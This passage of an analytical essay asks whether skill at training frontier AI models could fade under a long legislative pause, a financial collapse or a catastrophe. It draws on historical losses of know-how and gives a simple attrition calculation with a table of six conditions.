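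On a more hopeful reading, the skill has moved into the weights, which a company can copy and keep after its researchers retire. A model that can lead a quarter of a company's research must have some of the judgment that research requires. The company can also record every command the model runs and every result, which is much more than Rocketdyne got from interviewing its engineers.

However, Claude does this work using Anthropic's private code, internal records and computers, and experienced people check the results. The weights alone might be much less useful to people outside Anthropic.

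A laboratory could become much better at training models while its staff became unable to do it without AI. If a short disruption left the weights and chips intact, relying on AI would probably help, because the model could train new staff and do much of the work itself. But if a disaster destroyed the chips, the survivors would be worse off than a team that had learned to do everything without AI.

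### Could demand for frontier AI disappear?

Most modern losses of know-how began when customers stopped buying. People use AI too widely for that to happen soon in the ordinary way, but a ban, a financial collapse or a catastrophe could stop the largest training runs.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

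If a pause lasted long enough, some skills would probably fade. Nobody would encounter the faults that appear only in the largest training runs, and beginners would have no such runs to learn from. The American teams that carried out nuclear tests dispersed even though the government had ordered the laboratories to stay ready to resume testing. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build might see the loss of AI skills as an advantage of a long pause, as MacKenzie and Spinardi saw an advantage in the loss of bomb-making skills.

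But a pause could leave a lot of related work legal. Engineers who train small models still choose data and investigate loss spikes, and those who run existing models still have to keep thousands of chips working. How much practice they got would depend on which models the law covered. The narrower ban would presumably allow most training to continue, while a ban that covered today's leading models would allow much less.

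An American ban would not stop Chinese companies, which could later teach anyone they chose. Even a worldwide ban would differ from the loss of customers that ended Dhaka muslin, because many people would still want frontier models. Some governments might pay for secret research, and companies might keep a few specialists in case the law changed.

A financial collapse would probably do less damage to the skill. Training one model costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the 2025 Brookings article. If investors stopped funding the largest runs, those runs could end quickly. But many customers would still pay for AI, and companies would have good reason to keep improving their models cheaply. Practitioners would still have smaller runs to work on, much as Rocketdyne's engineers had the Space Shuttle to work on after Apollo.

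A major war or severe pandemic could be worse because it might kill practitioners, destroy chip factories and bankrupt AI companies all at once. Survivors might still want AI but need food and electricity first. They would then have to rebuild expertise, factories and companies at the same time, with few specialists free to help.

### What 4% a year would do

Suppose a worldwide halt lasts for decades. Each year 4% of the remaining practitioners die, retire or become unwilling to return, and nobody trains replacements. The share left after t years is

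share remaining = 0.96^t

If there were 3,000 people at the start, about 1,500 (half) would remain after 17 years and about 590 (a fifth) after 40.

Real departures would be less steady than this. Many AI researchers are young, so few would die or retire in the first two decades, but a halt would push most of them into other jobs almost at once. They might be willing to come back, but their skills would have faded. The calculation ignores this and treats someone who last trained a model 30 years ago as fully competent. It also leaves out logs, code and surviving models, which would help newcomers.

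A specialty can also disappear even when many people remain overall. Suppose one company's training method depends on ten specialties, with five people in each, and everyone is equally likely to leave. The chance that at least one person remains in every specialty is about 73% after 17 years but only 2% after 40. If 15 such companies pooled their staff, each specialty would start with 75 people, and all ten would almost certainly still have someone after 40 years. In practice, the companies might have used different methods, but their staff could probably fill many of each other's gaps.

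### The six conditions

The table applies the six conditions to the people who train models. The last row assumes a worldwide halt lasting decades, with smaller models still allowed.

| | Few practitioners | Unrecorded process knowledge | Vanished demand | Single source | Secrecy | No outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier models today | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
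| Frontier models after a long halt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Partly |

A few thousand practitioners in about 15 organisations is a small number for such an important technology, but far more than the staff of one plant. Companies keep secrets from one another, but their employees change jobs so often that many of those secrets probably spread, which helps protect the knowledge from being lost. A long halt would remove this protection along with the demand for the skills, because companies that had stopped training models would have little reason to hire one another's staff.

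The entries for unrecorded knowledge are the least certain, because they depend on what competent strangers could do with the records alone. The K2-Horizon release would allow a good small-scale test, because it includes the training data, code, logs and 380 checkpoints, and its smallest model has only about a billion parameters. A frontier company could run a harder test privately by giving a few capable newcomers the records of an old training run and asking them to repeat part of it without speaking to anyone who worked on it. Livermore ran a similar test in 1964, asking newcomers to design a nuclear bomb from material in a library.
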